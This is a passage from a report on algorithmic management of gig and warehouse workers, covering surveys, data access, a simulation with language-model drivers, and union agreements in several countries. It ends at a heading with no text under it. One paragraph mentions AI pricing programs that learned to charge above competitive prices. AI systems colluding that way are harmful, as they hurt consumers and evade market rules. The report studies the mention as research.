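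Participants also take a risk, because trip records show where and when someone works, and a company could use them to identify a driver even without a name. FairFare stores personal details separately from trips and lets drivers delete their data, but a court could still order the researchers to hand over records. Some Colorado drivers refused to join despite repeated invitations from their union.

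New York and Chicago require ride-hailing companies to supply trip data, which the cities publish, so researchers can study trips there without recruiting drivers one by one. But researchers cannot link trips in the public files to individual drivers, so they could not use them to follow drivers through a change in pricing, as the Oxford team did with 114 people.

The changes to the GDPR proposed in the Digital Omnibus could make it harder for workers to pool their data. Pooling would be much easier if companies gave better replies to data requests. If Uber had included a trip identifier and kept the meaning of its columns constant, the researchers would not have had to match payments by the minute, and they would have known how much of the fares Uber kept in the year before it changed how it paid drivers.

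## Surveys and experiments on what workers know and do

The drivers in the British and Colorado audits had signed up through a campaign group or a union. Surveys also reach workers who have never asked for their data, so they give a rough idea of how many employers tell their staff about the software that manages them. Finding out what workers do with this knowledge is harder, because it takes an experiment or at least a comparison between people who know the rules and people who do not.

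### Managers and workers give different counts

In the OECD survey, an average of 79% of managers in France, Germany, Italy and Spain said their firms had at least one tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers, compared with 90% in the United States and 40% in Japan. Workers report much less use of such tools. In the European Working Conditions Survey of 2024, presented in Eurofound's *A new world of work*, 17% of workers said a computer program monitors their performance to a large or some extent, 16% said one allocates their tasks, and 10% said one determines when they work.

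Both sets of figures could be right. A manager answers for the whole firm, so a company that tracks its delivery vans but not its accountants counts as a user. The OECD also acknowledges that its broad definition raises the totals, since it includes software that only collects data on workers. Wording also matters in surveys of workers. The European Parliament's resolution cites shares of about 27% for both monitoring and task allocation in the same year.

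Workers' ignorance may explain part of the gap, because they cannot report a system that nobody has told them about. In *Algorithmic Management*, Holubová (2022) surveyed 1,395 workers. About a third knew that their workplace used algorithmic management tools, a third believed it did not, and the rest did not know.

### Who says the employer told them

Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) surveyed 26,415 people across the EU in April and May 2024. It asked those in work whether their employer had told them about the use of digital technologies, including AI, to manage activities in their workplace. Employers and managers also answered a matching question about what they had told their staff. Respondents could choose more than one kind of information.

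| Answer | Workers | Employers and managers |
|---|---|---|
| Informed in some way | 49% | 53% |
| Made aware, without details | 16% | 16% |
| Detailed explanation, including drawbacks and rights | 18% | 22% |
| Access to personal data | 12% | 11% |
| Results of the automated analysis | 6% | 7% |
| Not informed | 45% | 38% |

Managers report slightly more disclosure than workers do. The gap is four points, or about six if one leaves out people who did not know or said the question did not apply to them. But the managers and workers came from different firms, so nobody can check one group's answers against the other's.

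Differences within the workforce are larger. 61% of managers said their employer had informed them, compared with 42% of manual workers. The share was 55% among people who stayed in education until at least age 20 and 31% among those who left by age 15. These figures suggest that a supervisor who receives warehouse rankings is more likely to know about the software than the pickers it ranks.

None of these percentages measures compliance with the law. Interviewers asked everyone in work, so some of the 45% may have heard nothing because their employer had no such software. The survey's definition of digital technologies also included laptops and video calls. Only 24% of people with a current or past job said their workplace had used digital technologies to monitor workers, so many of the 49% had probably heard about something less intrusive than monitoring. The detailed explanation that 18%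 received is closest to the disclosure the Platform Work Directive requires, though that share could be higher among workers managed by software.

In Spain, 52% of workers said their employer had not informed them about algorithmic management, three years after the country gave works councils the right to know the parameters of these systems. Companies can comply without telling individual workers anything, and the survey does not show how many councils received the information or passed it on.

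Finland had the highest share of workers who said their employer had informed them, at 65%. Yet only 41% of Finnish employers and managers said they had done so, the lowest share in the EU, and another 35% apparently did not know. FEPS, a centre-left think tank, summarises a separate Finnish survey in which fewer than half of respondents were happy with what their employer told them or thought they had a say in how it used algorithms.

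### Consultation, as employers describe it

Nearly 90% of the managers in the OECD survey said their firm had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, regular audits or a complaints channel. Almost two-thirds said their firm consulted workers or their representatives. However, *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a response from TUAC, the trade union committee that advises the OECD, points out that the firms mainly consulted managers. TUAC campaigns for stronger rights, so it has an interest in this reading, but the reading fits the European finding that managers are told more than manual workers.

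Managers still had doubts about the tools despite the safeguards. Nearly two-thirds of those whose firms used the tools reported at least one problem, most often that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision. The managers who could not follow the tools' logic would struggle to explain a ranking to a picker, regardless of the firm's guidelines.

Unions describe less consultation than managers do. In *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI* (Desmarais, 2025), Tea Jarc of the ETUC said that many workplaces introduce new algorithms or performance metrics without informing unions or workers. She gave no figure and added that many unions lack the expertise to deal with the subject. In Holubová's survey, some workers said their unions had discussed automated surveillance with the employer, but a third had noticed no union activity.

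### What drivers want to know

In *Rideshare Transparency* (2025), Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues collected more than a million posts and comments from Reddit forums for Uber and Lyft drivers. They used a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to pick out harms that drivers traced to missing information. They also interviewed nine drivers in the northeastern United States, who marked up screenshots of the apps to show what they would change.

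The same four subjects appeared in both sources: promotions, fares, routes and the allocation of rides. An Uber promotion called a "quest", for example, might pay a driver an extra $25 for completing ten trips within a set period. A driver who has finished nine must decide whether to keep waiting without knowing whether the app will send her a tenth in time.

Much of the information the drivers wanted was about a ride, their own record or the company's policies, and only some of it concerned how the algorithms work. A driver who can see the destination and the pay before she accepts a job can make a sensible choice without knowing how the software set the price. But she would need to know the pricing rule to find out whether the software treats her worse than her colleagues.

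The researchers think platforms have little incentive to supply this information, so they propose that regulators require regular public reports. Even with a million comments, their evidence shows what bothers drivers better than it shows how many are bothered, because people who post on English-language forums may be unusually dissatisfied or unusually interested in the algorithms.

### Losing an account in Texas

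The Texas survey that Simet and Bacciarelli cited also covered what platforms told workers after deactivating them. Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 platform workers in the state in 2023 and published the results in *The Gig Trap* (2025). Forty of the workers said a platform had deactivated them at least once. Of those 40, a third had received no explanation, most described the explanation as unclear or "not very" clear, and more than a third could not work out how to appeal.

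Nearly half of the 40 workers said the company eventually cleared them of wrongdoing. Human Rights Watch takes this as a sign of a high error rate, but says its results do not apply to other workers because it did not draw a random sample. Workers who lost their accounts for good may also have left platform work and been harder to find, which would inflate the share who were cleared. There are too few cases to tell reliably whether a clear explanation improved a worker's chances of being cleared.

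Two of the organisation's interviews suggest that an explanation helps when it is specific enough for the worker to answer. The delivery company Favor accused Lucy M. of failing to complete a particular delivery, and she responded with photographs and location data. Favor restored her account a week later, though she still fell behind on her rent.

An explanation is of little use to a worker if contesting a mistake is harder than accepting it. Sandra C. also had strong evidence but did not use it. The grocery-delivery company Shipt told her that more than 10% of her deliveries were late and that she had to take an online course. Her screenshots showed one late delivery out of more than 60 that month. She took the course because it seemed easier than appealing. Shipt then deactivated her for not completing it, and she had to take it twice more to get her account back.

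### Experiments with explanations

An experiment can separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the decision itself. René Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) reports one with 103 students in an online course who graded each other's essays. An algorithm corrected the grades for bias among the graders, and each student received one of three levels of explanation. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they also got an explanation of how it worked. A still more detailed explanation lowered their trust again. The level of explanation made no difference to trust among students who got the grade they expected.

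If workers react the same way, an explanation would matter most to those who receive bad news, and a short one might reassure them more than a full one. But trust is a doubtful measure of success, because a worker who trusts a wrong score is less likely to contest it.

*The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes a 15-day field experiment at a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba. Half of the pickers received their lists of goods from a machine that supposedly used an algorithm, and the other half received theirs from a person. The same rule determined the lists in both groups. The pickers who thought an algorithm was assigning their work considered the process fairer and picked about 16–18% more efficiently. An employer could therefore improve perceived fairness and effort without making the assignment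 any fairer, so surveys of how fair workers find a system are weak evidence of how it treats them.

Information can also correct mistaken beliefs about working conditions. In *Understanding, Challenging, and Demystifying Perceptions of Gig Worker Vulnerabilities*, De Jong, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) showed 236 online gig workers five statements that the researchers regarded as myths, including that gig workers are not monitored during work hours and that people who do the same work on the same task get the same pay. All but nine participants agreed with at least one statement. Their agreement fell after they explained their view and read a counterargument from an expert or a language model.

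One of the statements was that gig workers have the flexibility to make a living at convenient hours. That may be true for some gig workers, so not all of the 227 participants who agreed with at least one statement were clearly wrong. The experiment measured what participants said straight after reading an argument, and did not test whether they later requested their data, refused a job or joined a union.

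*Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) studied consultation instead of explanation. Workers at three German manufacturing firms took part in a laboratory experiment with a simulated algorithmic management system, whose settings affected both productivity and job quality. The experiment could test whether consultation leads to settings that benefit both employers and workers, which a satisfaction survey cannot do. Milanez says confirming the findings will require more participants, sectors and countries.

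### A simulated city with the rules disclosed

Companies often object that workers will exploit the rules once they know them. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (Wang and Fielbaum, October 2026) examines this objection in a simulation where language models played ride-hailing drivers. The models could see the platform's rules in some runs but not in others.

The main simulation covers 20 hours in Manhattan, with 500 drivers and 52,461 ride requests sampled from taxi records of 23 March 2016. Each driver keeps 70% of the fare. Whenever a driver must make a decision, a cheap language model called Jev receives a description of the situation, an instruction to maximise that driver's own net income and a list of options. The driver can accept or reject a passenger, stay put, or drive to another zone.

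Fares rise when a zone is short of drivers. If a zone has had 20 recent requests and has eight idle drivers and four more on their way, the platform counts eight requests as uncovered. That is 40% of the requests, so fares are 40% above the base rate.

To reduce shortages, the platform also offers idle drivers money to drive to another zone. The researchers compared two policies for deciding where to send them.

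- **Reactive.** The platform counts the requests that each zone has just lost for lack of a driver, and sends idle drivers to cover them with as little travel as possible.
- **Anticipatory.** The platform forecasts requests and pays a driver to move only if it expects the extra commission to exceed the payment.

In the disclosed runs, the drivers' instructions included six plain-language paragraphs on matching, fares, relocation offers and the effect of a driver's own behaviour. The researchers wrote them to the level of detail that Article 9 of the directive requires, without formulas or numbers. In the hidden runs, that part was empty. The model answered all 17 questions correctly in a multiple-choice test on the rules.

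| | Reactive, hidden | Reactive, disclosed | Anticipatory, hidden | Anticipatory, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relocation offers accepted | 22% | 75% | 19% | 73% |
| Relocation pay per driver per day | $16.01 | $22.88 | $4.15 | $5.39 |
| Platform's daily profit | $148,040 | $142,620 | $150,960 | $151,290 |
| Effect of disclosure on a driver's daily income | – | –$2.80 | – | +$4.70 |

Disclosure made the drivers follow the platform's suggestions far more often under both policies. Under the reactive policy, this reduced the platform's profit by 3.7%. When the rules were hidden, drivers turned down most offers but often drove to the same places anyway, without the payment. Once they knew the rules, they accepted the paid offers more often.

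The extra payments brought in no extra commission. Almost half came after 8 p.m., when the policy was still sending drivers to zones that had lost requests during the evening peak. By the time the drivers arrived, few people there wanted a ride.

Under the reactive policy, disclosure reduced drivers' earnings as well as the platform's profit. Each driver received $6.87 more a day in relocation pay but lost about $9 in fares. Under the anticipatory policy, disclosure hardly changed the platform's profit, and drivers earned slightly more. Under both policies, drivers' daily income changed by less than 1%.

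Wang and Fielbaum describe the anticipatory policy as a "win-win-win", in which drivers' income, the platform's profit and the share of passengers served all rise by 10–12% compared with a scenario where drivers obey every instruction. Nearly all of the gain appears even when the rules are hidden, because self-interested drivers leave quiet zones without waiting for an offer. Disclosing the rules added 0.2% to the platform's profit, which is too little to mean much on a single simulated day.

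The researchers also tested fleets in which only some drivers used the language model and the rest obeyed the platform. When 100 drivers used the model under the reactive policy, they earned about $30 a day more than the obedient drivers if the rules were hidden, but only about $15 more if the rules were disclosed. That gap should have widened if disclosure mainly helped people exploit the system. Under the anticipatory policy, it did widen a little. When half the fleet used the model, disclosure reduced the obedient drivers' earnings by $7.40 a day, so workers who do not use the information could still lose from it.

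### Whether workers would exploit the rules

The simulation gives some support to companies' case against disclosure, because disclosure cost the platform money under its reactive policy. But the drivers caused the loss by accepting offers that the platform had chosen to send them, and the policy had worked well only because drivers misunderstood it. The platform could fix the policy by no longer paying for journeys that bring in no passengers.

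The fare rule gave drivers a better opportunity for real manipulation. If four of the eight idle drivers in the earlier example stopped counting as available, the shortage would rise from 40% to 60%, and fares would rise with it. In a smaller version of the simulation, with ten drivers and three zones, drivers could read in the disclosed rules that rejecting a passenger could raise the next fare in the zone, but they still rejected almost none. A driver who rejected a passenger lost a guaranteed fare and went to the back of the queue, while any higher fare that followed might go to another driver in the zone.

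Real drivers have found a way round that problem by acting together. Wang and Fielbaum cite research on drivers who log off at the same time to push up prices, then log back on to collect the higher fares. One study, by Schröder and colleagues, documented unusual shortages of drivers at 137 locations around the world. Drivers did not need a disclosure law to do this, since anyone who drives for a while can see that prices rise when cars are scarce. The simulated drivers could not log off or talk to each other, so the simulation provides little evidence about the best-documented form of exploitation.

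A company can often respond by changing the rule instead of hiding it. According to one theoretical study in their review, a minimum price would stop drivers from repeatedly logging off and returning. Another describes a way to set prices by place and time that leaves drivers no reason to turn down a ride.

Platforms already publish exact rules when they want workers to act on them. In a pilot scheme, the American delivery company DoorDash gave first pick of its best-paid orders to couriers who accepted 70% of offers, completed 95% of the orders they accepted, kept a customer rating of 4.7 and made 100 deliveries in 30 days. Human Rights Watch argues that such targets push people to take orders that pay less than the minimum wage. Susan, a driver in Nairobi interviewed for the organisation's *Algorithms of Exploitation*, accepts trips that feel unsafe because she knows that refusing them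 lowers her rating.

The Manhattan simulation did not test fraud checks, where companies have the strongest case for secrecy, or any rule on scores or suspensions.

### How far simulated drivers can stand in for real ones

Wang and Fielbaum designed their simulated drivers to represent an AI assistant to which a driver could hand the app and the published rules, not to imitate human drivers. They say they have not checked the behaviour against real people. A driver who follows such an assistant's advice all day might act much like the simulation, but a tired driver who never opened the rules would not.

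The choice of language model also affects the results. In the small version, the researchers ran both Jev and Claude Haiku 5.5, a model that reasons before it answers. Under the reactive policy, disclosure cut the platform's profit by 15% with Jev and raised it by almost half with Haiku. With both models, drivers made fewer unpaid journeys once they had the rules, but Haiku's drivers had been making far more, so cutting back brought them closer to passengers. The Manhattan runs used only Jev, so the 3.7% loss might shrink or even become a gain with another model. People could also behave differently from both models.

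The simulated drivers also knew more than real ones do. Even in the hidden runs, they saw the requests, idle drivers and current fare in every zone. Human Rights Watch reports that Uber's drivers have extremely limited insight into demand. A real driver given the same six paragraphs might be unable to act on them without that data, or might learn more from them because she knew less to begin with.

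In other respects the simulated drivers were less capable than real ones. They remembered only what their instructions told them about earlier days, while a person can test a rule for months and compare notes with colleagues. The researchers mention an experiment in which AI pricing programs that kept notes ended up charging more than the competitive price, so they treat their own result as a minimum for how much collusion drivers might learn. Passengers in the simulation could not refuse a fare, and drivers could not switch to a rival app.

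A platform could get better evidence by giving the explanation first to drivers in randomly chosen cities and comparing their rejections, log-offs and earnings with those of drivers in other cities. It would have to choose whole cities because drivers in the same city share what they learn and compete for the same passengers.

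## What unions and works councils have obtained in practice

A courier can use an explanation of her score to contest it, and her union can ask the company to change how it scores everyone. Few of these negotiations are publicly documented from the first request to the finished software. The most useful cases concern delivery platforms in Spain, Italy and China, an American newsroom and two large German employers.

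### Just Eat's algorithm committee

In December 2021 the delivery company Just Eat signed an agreement with Spain's two largest unions, CCOO and UGT. Part of Article 68 covers algorithms. Rodríguez Fernández, Cruces Aguilera and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Collective Bargaining in the Platform Economy with Data and Algorithms*, set out its terms and tried to find out whether Just Eat had kept them.

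Just Eat's agreement requires it to tell workers' representatives which parameters, data and programming rules are used in systems that affect working conditions. Its examples include a courier's type of contract, contracted hours, preferred shifts and earlier days off. The company may not use data, including gender and nationality, that could lead to violations of fundamental rights, and it must ensure that humans oversee the software's decisions. It must also tell couriers when they are writing to a chatbot and may not use the conversation to punish them. A joint committee, with two members from each side, handles all information about the algorithms, and the company has promised to report any substantial change.

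Spanish law already entitled works councils to the parameters, so the agreement's main addition was the committee, where someone from the company would have to answer questions. By May 2025, almost three and a half years after the agreement, the committee had not started work. Rodríguez Fernández and colleagues describe it in one passage as not yet set up and in another as set up but inactive. A second agreement, signed in January 2025, covers more than 2,500 couriers, according to CCOO Servicios (2025). Under it, another committee must negotiate "the creation and launch" of the first, among other tasks.

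The researchers also tried to use couriers' own data to check whether Just Eat was following the agreement. They sent the company nine access requests and received three replies. One courier's file ran from November 2022 to July 2024. The scheduled shifts kept to the agreed maximum of nine hours a day and left at least 12 hours between workdays. But the login records showed that some of those breaks lasted only ten hours, because a shift ended late or the next began early.

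The same method could not test the promises about algorithms, because the files contained no customer ratings, acceptance rates or internal rankings. Couriers in the study believed that delivery platforms ranked them by how closely they matched estimated journey times, and that these estimates ignored traffic and weather. A working committee could have asked Just Eat whether the couriers were right.

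In October 2026 CCOO announced a similar agreement with Uber Eats for more than 8,000 couriers in Spain. It includes a permanent forum to discuss pay, working hours and algorithmic management. The agreement's value will depend on whether the forum meets and what information Uber Eats provides.

### A penalty for refusing trips

Ride-hailing drivers in Spain work for intermediary companies that hold the vehicle licences, while an app such as Uber or Cabify allocates the trips. Unions therefore bargain with employers who do not run the software. Rodríguez Fernández and colleagues found nothing in the sector's agreements about drivers' data or the algorithms that allocate work and evaluate drivers.

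Several of the agreements punish drivers for turning down trips. Under the text shared by the Madrid, Málaga and Vecttor group agreements, a driver who refuses three trips in a month without good reason commits a minor offence. Four to six refusals are a serious offence, and seven or more are a very serious one. CCOO declined to sign the Madrid agreement because of its pay and working-time rules, but both CCOO and UGT signed the Vecttor one.

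These drivers know exactly what penalty they can face for a refusal, whereas Marta knows less about the effects of her acceptance rate. They can also argue that a refusal was justified. But a union that negotiates a readable rule may still get a strict one. Here the penalty is harsher than a lower score, and the unions have accepted the app's count of refusals as grounds for discipline.

### Foodinho and the Palermo unions

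Italian unions had to go to court for information. Article 28 of Italy's Workers' Statute lets a union's local branch ask a judge for a quick order against an employer that obstructs it. On 19 January 2023, three Palermo branches of CGIL, the country's largest union confederation, used this procedure against Uber Eats. The order of the Tribunale di Palermo (2023) records that the company had not recognised a safety representative elected by the riders or made its risk assessment available. The unions also wanted the information on automated systems that the 2022 transparency decree entitled them to.

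The judge ruled in the unions' favour on 31 March, only ten weeks after they filed. Uber Eats left Italy that summer, so the unions had little time to use what they had won.

A second Palermo order followed in June, against Foodinho, and the judge backed it with penalty payments. The 2023 amendment had by then narrowed employers' duty to inform unions about automated systems, but Foodinho still lost. Sgroi (2023), in *Rivendicazioni sindacali e nuovi diritti*, describes the two orders as the first known rulings on that duty and discusses the place of penalty payments in this procedure. Peluso (2023), in *Obbligo informativo e sistemi integralmente automatizzati*, examines both orders and the amendment.

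CGIL's branches in Turin brought a similar complaint on 4 May 2023, the date of the decree that narrowed the duty. The Tribunale di Torino (2023) heard it in July and ruled for them in August. The Uber drivers in Amsterdam took about three years to get an enforceable answer about their dismissals. The Italian unions were faster because they had a summary procedure and did not have to prove what the software had done to any particular rider.

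The Palermo unions also sued Foodinho for discrimination, because an order to disclose information does not change the software. ANSA (2023) reported that the company gave riders more points for completing more deliveries and for being available on evenings, weekends and public holidays. Riders with more points had a better choice of future shifts. In its judgment of 17 November, the Tribunale di Palermo (2023) held that this discriminated against riders who could not work those hours as easily, such as disabled people, older riders and those with particular family circumstances.

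The case resembles the one CGIL unions had won against Deliveroo in Bologna, but it addressed a broader disadvantage. Deliveroo's system disadvantaged riders on days when they went on strike, while Foodinho's could put a parent who was never free on Saturday nights at a disadvantage every week. Foodinho had an obvious commercial reason to reward Saturday work, since that is when people order food. It could have met the same need by paying more for those hours, without giving the riders who worked them first choice of all the other hours.

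The disclosure order may have helped the unions prepare the discrimination case, but they didn't depend on it, because Italy's data protection authority had already described Foodinho's scoring system publicly in 2021.

There is only weak evidence that the system then changed. The judgment upheld only part of the unions' claim. In an essay on the judgment, De Petris (2024) writes that it could lead platforms to rethink how they organise work. The data protection authority still found fault with the handling of the score in November 2024, but it may have been describing the system as it stood before the judgment.

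### Sixty days' notice at Politico

Journalists at the American news company Politico and its sister publication E&E News ratified their first union contract in 2024. It requires management to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

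Politico introduced two tools without giving the notice its contract required. Neither tool managed anyone, but the case is useful because an arbitrator had to decide what to do when an employer ignored the kind of clause a warehouse union might want for its scanners.

The first tool posted live summaries of the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate in 2024. The second, Report-Builder, launched in March 2025 and wrote reports of about 500 words for paying subscribers. The union did not need access to the software, because its members could read the published output. NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO's AI Violations* says that one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide forbids, and credited political actions to the wrong people.

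NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) reports that the arbitrator ruled for the union in November 2025. Management had not given the notice or the opportunity to bargain, and nobody had edited the tools' output before publication. After months of further talks, Politico agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive the live summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

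These details come from the union, which was also the trade publication Press Gazette's source for the arbitrator's findings. A union's press release is likely to omit points the union lost. But Politico's decision to give up both tools is a definite and rare result.

The dispute lasted about 21 months, from a convention in August 2024 to May 2026, and Report-Builder stayed in use for more than a year of that time. A picker disciplined under an unlawfully introduced system would have to live with the discipline for as long, unless the arbitrator also cancelled her warnings.

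Other American contracts restrict what a manager may do with the data. The Teamsters' national agreement with the parcel company UPS bars the company from dismissing a driver solely on the basis of GPS data, unless the driver has been dishonest. UPS can still track the van, but the rule protects drivers from tracking errors without requiring anyone to explain how the tracking works.

Call-centre workers have a similar need. Salaam's statement for the Communications Workers of America (CWA), on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, describes a survey of the union's call-centre members. Most respondents said automated feedback tools made their stress worse. They also reported more monitoring, and discipline based on it. Members with complaints may have been more likely to reply, and the union was arguing for a say over AI. CWA negotiated its first major AI terms for workers at ZeniMax, a video-game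 company owned by Microsoft, where few people do call-centre work.

### German agreements made before launch

A German works council can usually delay monitoring software until it has agreed terms, so companies often come to it with a problem they want to solve quickly.

Deutsche Telekom wanted to introduce Eightfold, an AI system that helps fill vacancies and staff projects. According to Bargmann (2025), in *KI-unterstützte Prozesse im Personalmanagement*, the company's recruiters had so many posts to fill and took so long to fill them that outside applicants were going elsewhere. These hiring delays gave the works council leverage, but also a reason to cooperate, since unfilled posts mean more work for existing staff.

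The group works council at IBM's German companies was concerned that so many AI systems were coming that negotiating each one from scratch would take up most of its time. Its chair, Frank Remers, told the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2022), a foundation linked to Germany's unions, that the group had had a framework agreement on IT since "the last millennium". The council had found that agreement useful and wanted an equivalent for AI. A research project with the service union ver.di and the federal labour ministry provided the basis for the negotiations, so the council did not have to rely on the company to tell it which risks mattered.

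A framework agreement settles the procedure once. It might set out what the company must document about any new system and which kinds of system the council must approve individually. For a minor update, the company would then follow the agreed steps instead of negotiating again. The council risks consenting in general terms to something it would have refused had it seen the details.

Employers now treat such terms as normal. Bitkom's *KI und Mitbestimmung* (2026), a guide to AI works agreements from Germany's digital industry association, has separate chapters on changes to AI systems, monitoring of behaviour and performance, the works council's rights of control, and settling disputes. As a model text, however, it does not show how often councils obtain these terms.

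It is hard to establish how much German works councils change. If a council had a weekly ranking of pickers removed from scanner software before launch, the pickers' records would contain no period with the ranking to compare against. An outsider would have to compare the supplier's standard settings with those the council allowed, and companies seldom publish either.

### Late orders at Ele.me

Chinese platforms have negotiated over delivery times and penalties. In July 2023 Ele.me, Alibaba's delivery platform, signed a collective contract covering about three million couriers at a meeting with 175 rider delegates. TechNode's *Alibaba's Ele.me enhances welfare benefits for 3 million delivery workers* (2023), relying on the state-owned *Workers' Daily*, reported that the basic fee would depend on local consumer prices, distance and route complexity. The contract also promised riders a "reasonable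 delivery time". A courier could learn from this which factors affect her fee, but not how much each adds or how many minutes count as reasonable.

The Shanghai authorities then brokered an agreement specifically about algorithms and labour rules in April 2025, which Li (2025), in *Ease the 'Electronic Whip' on Couriers*, calls China's first. Ten riders from around the country held further talks with management in September. According to iTiger's *Algorithm Negotiations Safeguard Safety and Fairness for Gig Workers*, the dispatch software gives priority to traffic restrictions and weather under the resulting agreement. When a restaurant falls behind, the system now automatically applies to have the rider's late order excused.

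That is a sensible change to a decision rule. With it, Marta would not have had to prove that a slow kitchen had made her late, provided the software detected that the kitchen was behind.

The evidence for the change is thin, however. It consists largely of favourable reports, and the account of the exemption comes from an Ele.me team leader. Nobody has published figures on penalties before and after the agreement. Ten riders are also too few to represent the workforce well. If it was still about three million, there was one representative for every 300,000 riders.

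A more serious doubt is whether the riders have independent representation. All legal unions in China belong to a single federation under the Communist Party. In *Workers have a say on digital rules through collective bargaining*, the chair of Ele.me's union thanks couriers on behalf of the company. China Labour Bulletin's *The Platform Economy* reports that the authorities arrested Chen Guojiang, who had campaigned for delivery workers' rights, in February 2021. The organisation wants the official union to admit couriers directly as members so that they can hold it to account.

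China nevertheless gives unions a right on paper that few other countries do. According to The Next Web, if a union asks, platforms must negotiate over the algorithms that control matters such as piece rates, task assignment and penalties, and must supply the information needed for the talks. A union willing to press a company could do a lot with this right.

### Why representatives leave their rights unused

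Spanish negotiators said their progress was slow because they had to deal with pay and working time first. Rodríguez Fernández and colleagues interviewed unions and employers' associations and were struck that neither side seemed particularly worried about the collection of workers' data. The unions wanted to negotiate the algorithm, or at least to know its criteria, but many of their negotiators had not been trained to do so.

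Both sides in Spain thought that negotiators needed only enough knowledge to notice that software was making a decision and to ask what biases it might have. NIdiL, CGIL's union for riders and other non-standard workers, takes a similar approach in *Controvento* (2026), a manual for its organisers. Local representatives learn to recognise a suspicious practice and report it to national coordinators and lawyers, who decide whether to go to court. Three lawyers appear for the unions in both the Turin case and the Palermo discrimination case. This arrangement uses scarce expertise efficiently, but it limits the union to a few cases at a time. CWA likewise shares contract language with its local leaders through a bargaining toolkit.

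German works councils can call on specialists more easily, and some researchers also advise councils for a living. *KI und algorithmische Systeme verstehen, bewerten und begrenzen* (Grasy, Seibold and Klengel, 2024), a practical guide co-written by one of these researchers, Jonas Grasy, draws on examples from workplaces. AI still causes German representatives difficulties. In a workshop with 26 worker representatives, Koehne et al. (2023) found that they were helping each other through networks of works councils, using checklists in negotiations, and agreeing to pilot projects before committing themselves. A pilot suits a system that nobody can fully explain in advance, as long as the council can still reject the system afterwards.

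Uninformative documents are another obstacle. In the Spanish study, couriers and drivers made 32 requests for their data and received ten replies. The companies wrote at length about why they processed data and how they protected it, but supplied little that was useful for checking working conditions. Glovo sent PDF files without the location data needed to trace a delivery. Representatives who ask for the couriers' clock-in records get them only in anonymous form, so they can't follow one person's rest breaks from day to day.

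Sometimes the employer cannot explain the software's decision. If Uber blocks a ride-hailing driver in Spain, he may lose his job with the intermediary company that employs him. That company did not write the software and may not know the reason for the block, so his union can bargain with it at length without meeting anyone who could explain the decision.

Fear also stops people from asking. Many drivers and couriers who had been keen to join the Spanish study dropped out because they thought the company might retaliate. The researchers concluded that it was safer for elected representatives to make the request. But some representatives at ride-hailing companies reported that their employers had disciplined or dismissed them for union activity.

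Unions and employers in Spain agree that technology moves faster than bargaining, so they prefer to set up committees that can deal with each system as it arrives rather than write fixed rules that will soon be out of date. The reasoning is sound, but the committee Just Eat promised never met, so the promise changed nothing. A fixed ban on certain data, by contrast, applied from the day of signing.

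### Employers' complaints about delay and cost

Employers object most strongly where workers' representatives can stop them. The CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), written for heads of personnel, warns that a badly drafted agreement can lock a company into terms that are hard to keep. An agreement that names one product may need renegotiating when the supplier replaces it. The association recommends writing agreements for categories of use, such as scheduling or recruitment. IBM's works council wanted something similar for its own reasons.

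The same association advises companies to involve works councils early, because this makes AI easier to introduce. The CHRO Association's longer guide, *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), cites a study by the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, in which staff accepted AI more readily and work reportedly ran more smoothly where the works council had taken part in its introduction. This is a notable concession from an employers' body. The study does not prove that the council's involvement caused the improvement, because companies that consult early may also train their staff better or choose less intrusive software.

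Just Eat and Spain's main employers' confederation, CEOE, told Rodríguez Fernández and colleagues that they valued collective agreements because they could adapt them to new conditions faster than parliament could amend a law. Just Eat also wants an agreement for all delivery platforms. That would spread the cost, since a company that explains its software and pays couriers by the hour has to compete with others that do neither.

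None of this evidence measures how long consultation delays a system or what the delay costs, but Politico's experience provides one comparison. The company skipped a 60-day notice period and the bargaining that would have followed, then spent well over a year in a dispute and lost both products. Giving notice would probably be cheaper for an employer that expects its union to enforce the contract.

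### Whether a power to block makes the difference

| Case | What representatives could do | Evidence that the system changed |
|---|---|---|
| Just Eat, Spain | Receive information and discuss it | None by May 2025 |
| Foodinho, Italy | Get a court order for information, and sue for discrimination | Weak, despite two rulings against the company |
| Politico, US | Bargain, and take a breach to binding arbitration | Strong, because both tools have gone |
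| Telekom and IBM, Germany | Withhold consent to systems that can monitor staff | Hard to observe, because talks come before launch |
| Ele.me, China | Negotiate, with pressure from the authorities | Reports of automatic exemptions, but no figures |

A right to information achieved little on its own in these cases. Just Eat's unions had the most detailed promises about algorithms but obtained the least. The Palermo unions obtained more once they could cite a law that the scoring system broke.

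Politico's journalists could not veto the tools when the company launched them, but they had a precise clause, they could see the breach for themselves, and the arbitrator's decision bound the company. The company eventually withdrew the tools, much as Houston's school district stopped using secret scores to dismiss teachers. A clause such as "60 days' notice" is easy to enforce because both sides can count the days, while it is much harder to prove that an employer has failed to provide "human oversight".

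German councils probably have the most influence over workplace software, but the public evidence for this is weaker than the legal argument. Five cases from five countries also cannot isolate the effect of a veto, because the cases differ in other ways, such as union membership and how badly the employer wants the software.

Published cases also give too favourable a picture, because unions announce their victories and foundations choose agreements that other works councils can copy. Most agreements contain little or nothing about algorithms. *Estudio de la negociación colectiva en IA y Digitalización* searched Spanish collective agreements published from 2022 to 2024 and found the words "algorithm" or "artificial intelligence" in only 20 of them, or 0.4%. Some others may regulate automated systems under another name, and some of the 20 may mention them without regulating them.

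Some successes also go unrecorded. If a works council receives a clear description of a scheduling system and informally gets one setting changed, the outcome will not appear in press releases or law reports.

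## Whether disclosure laws changed the systems

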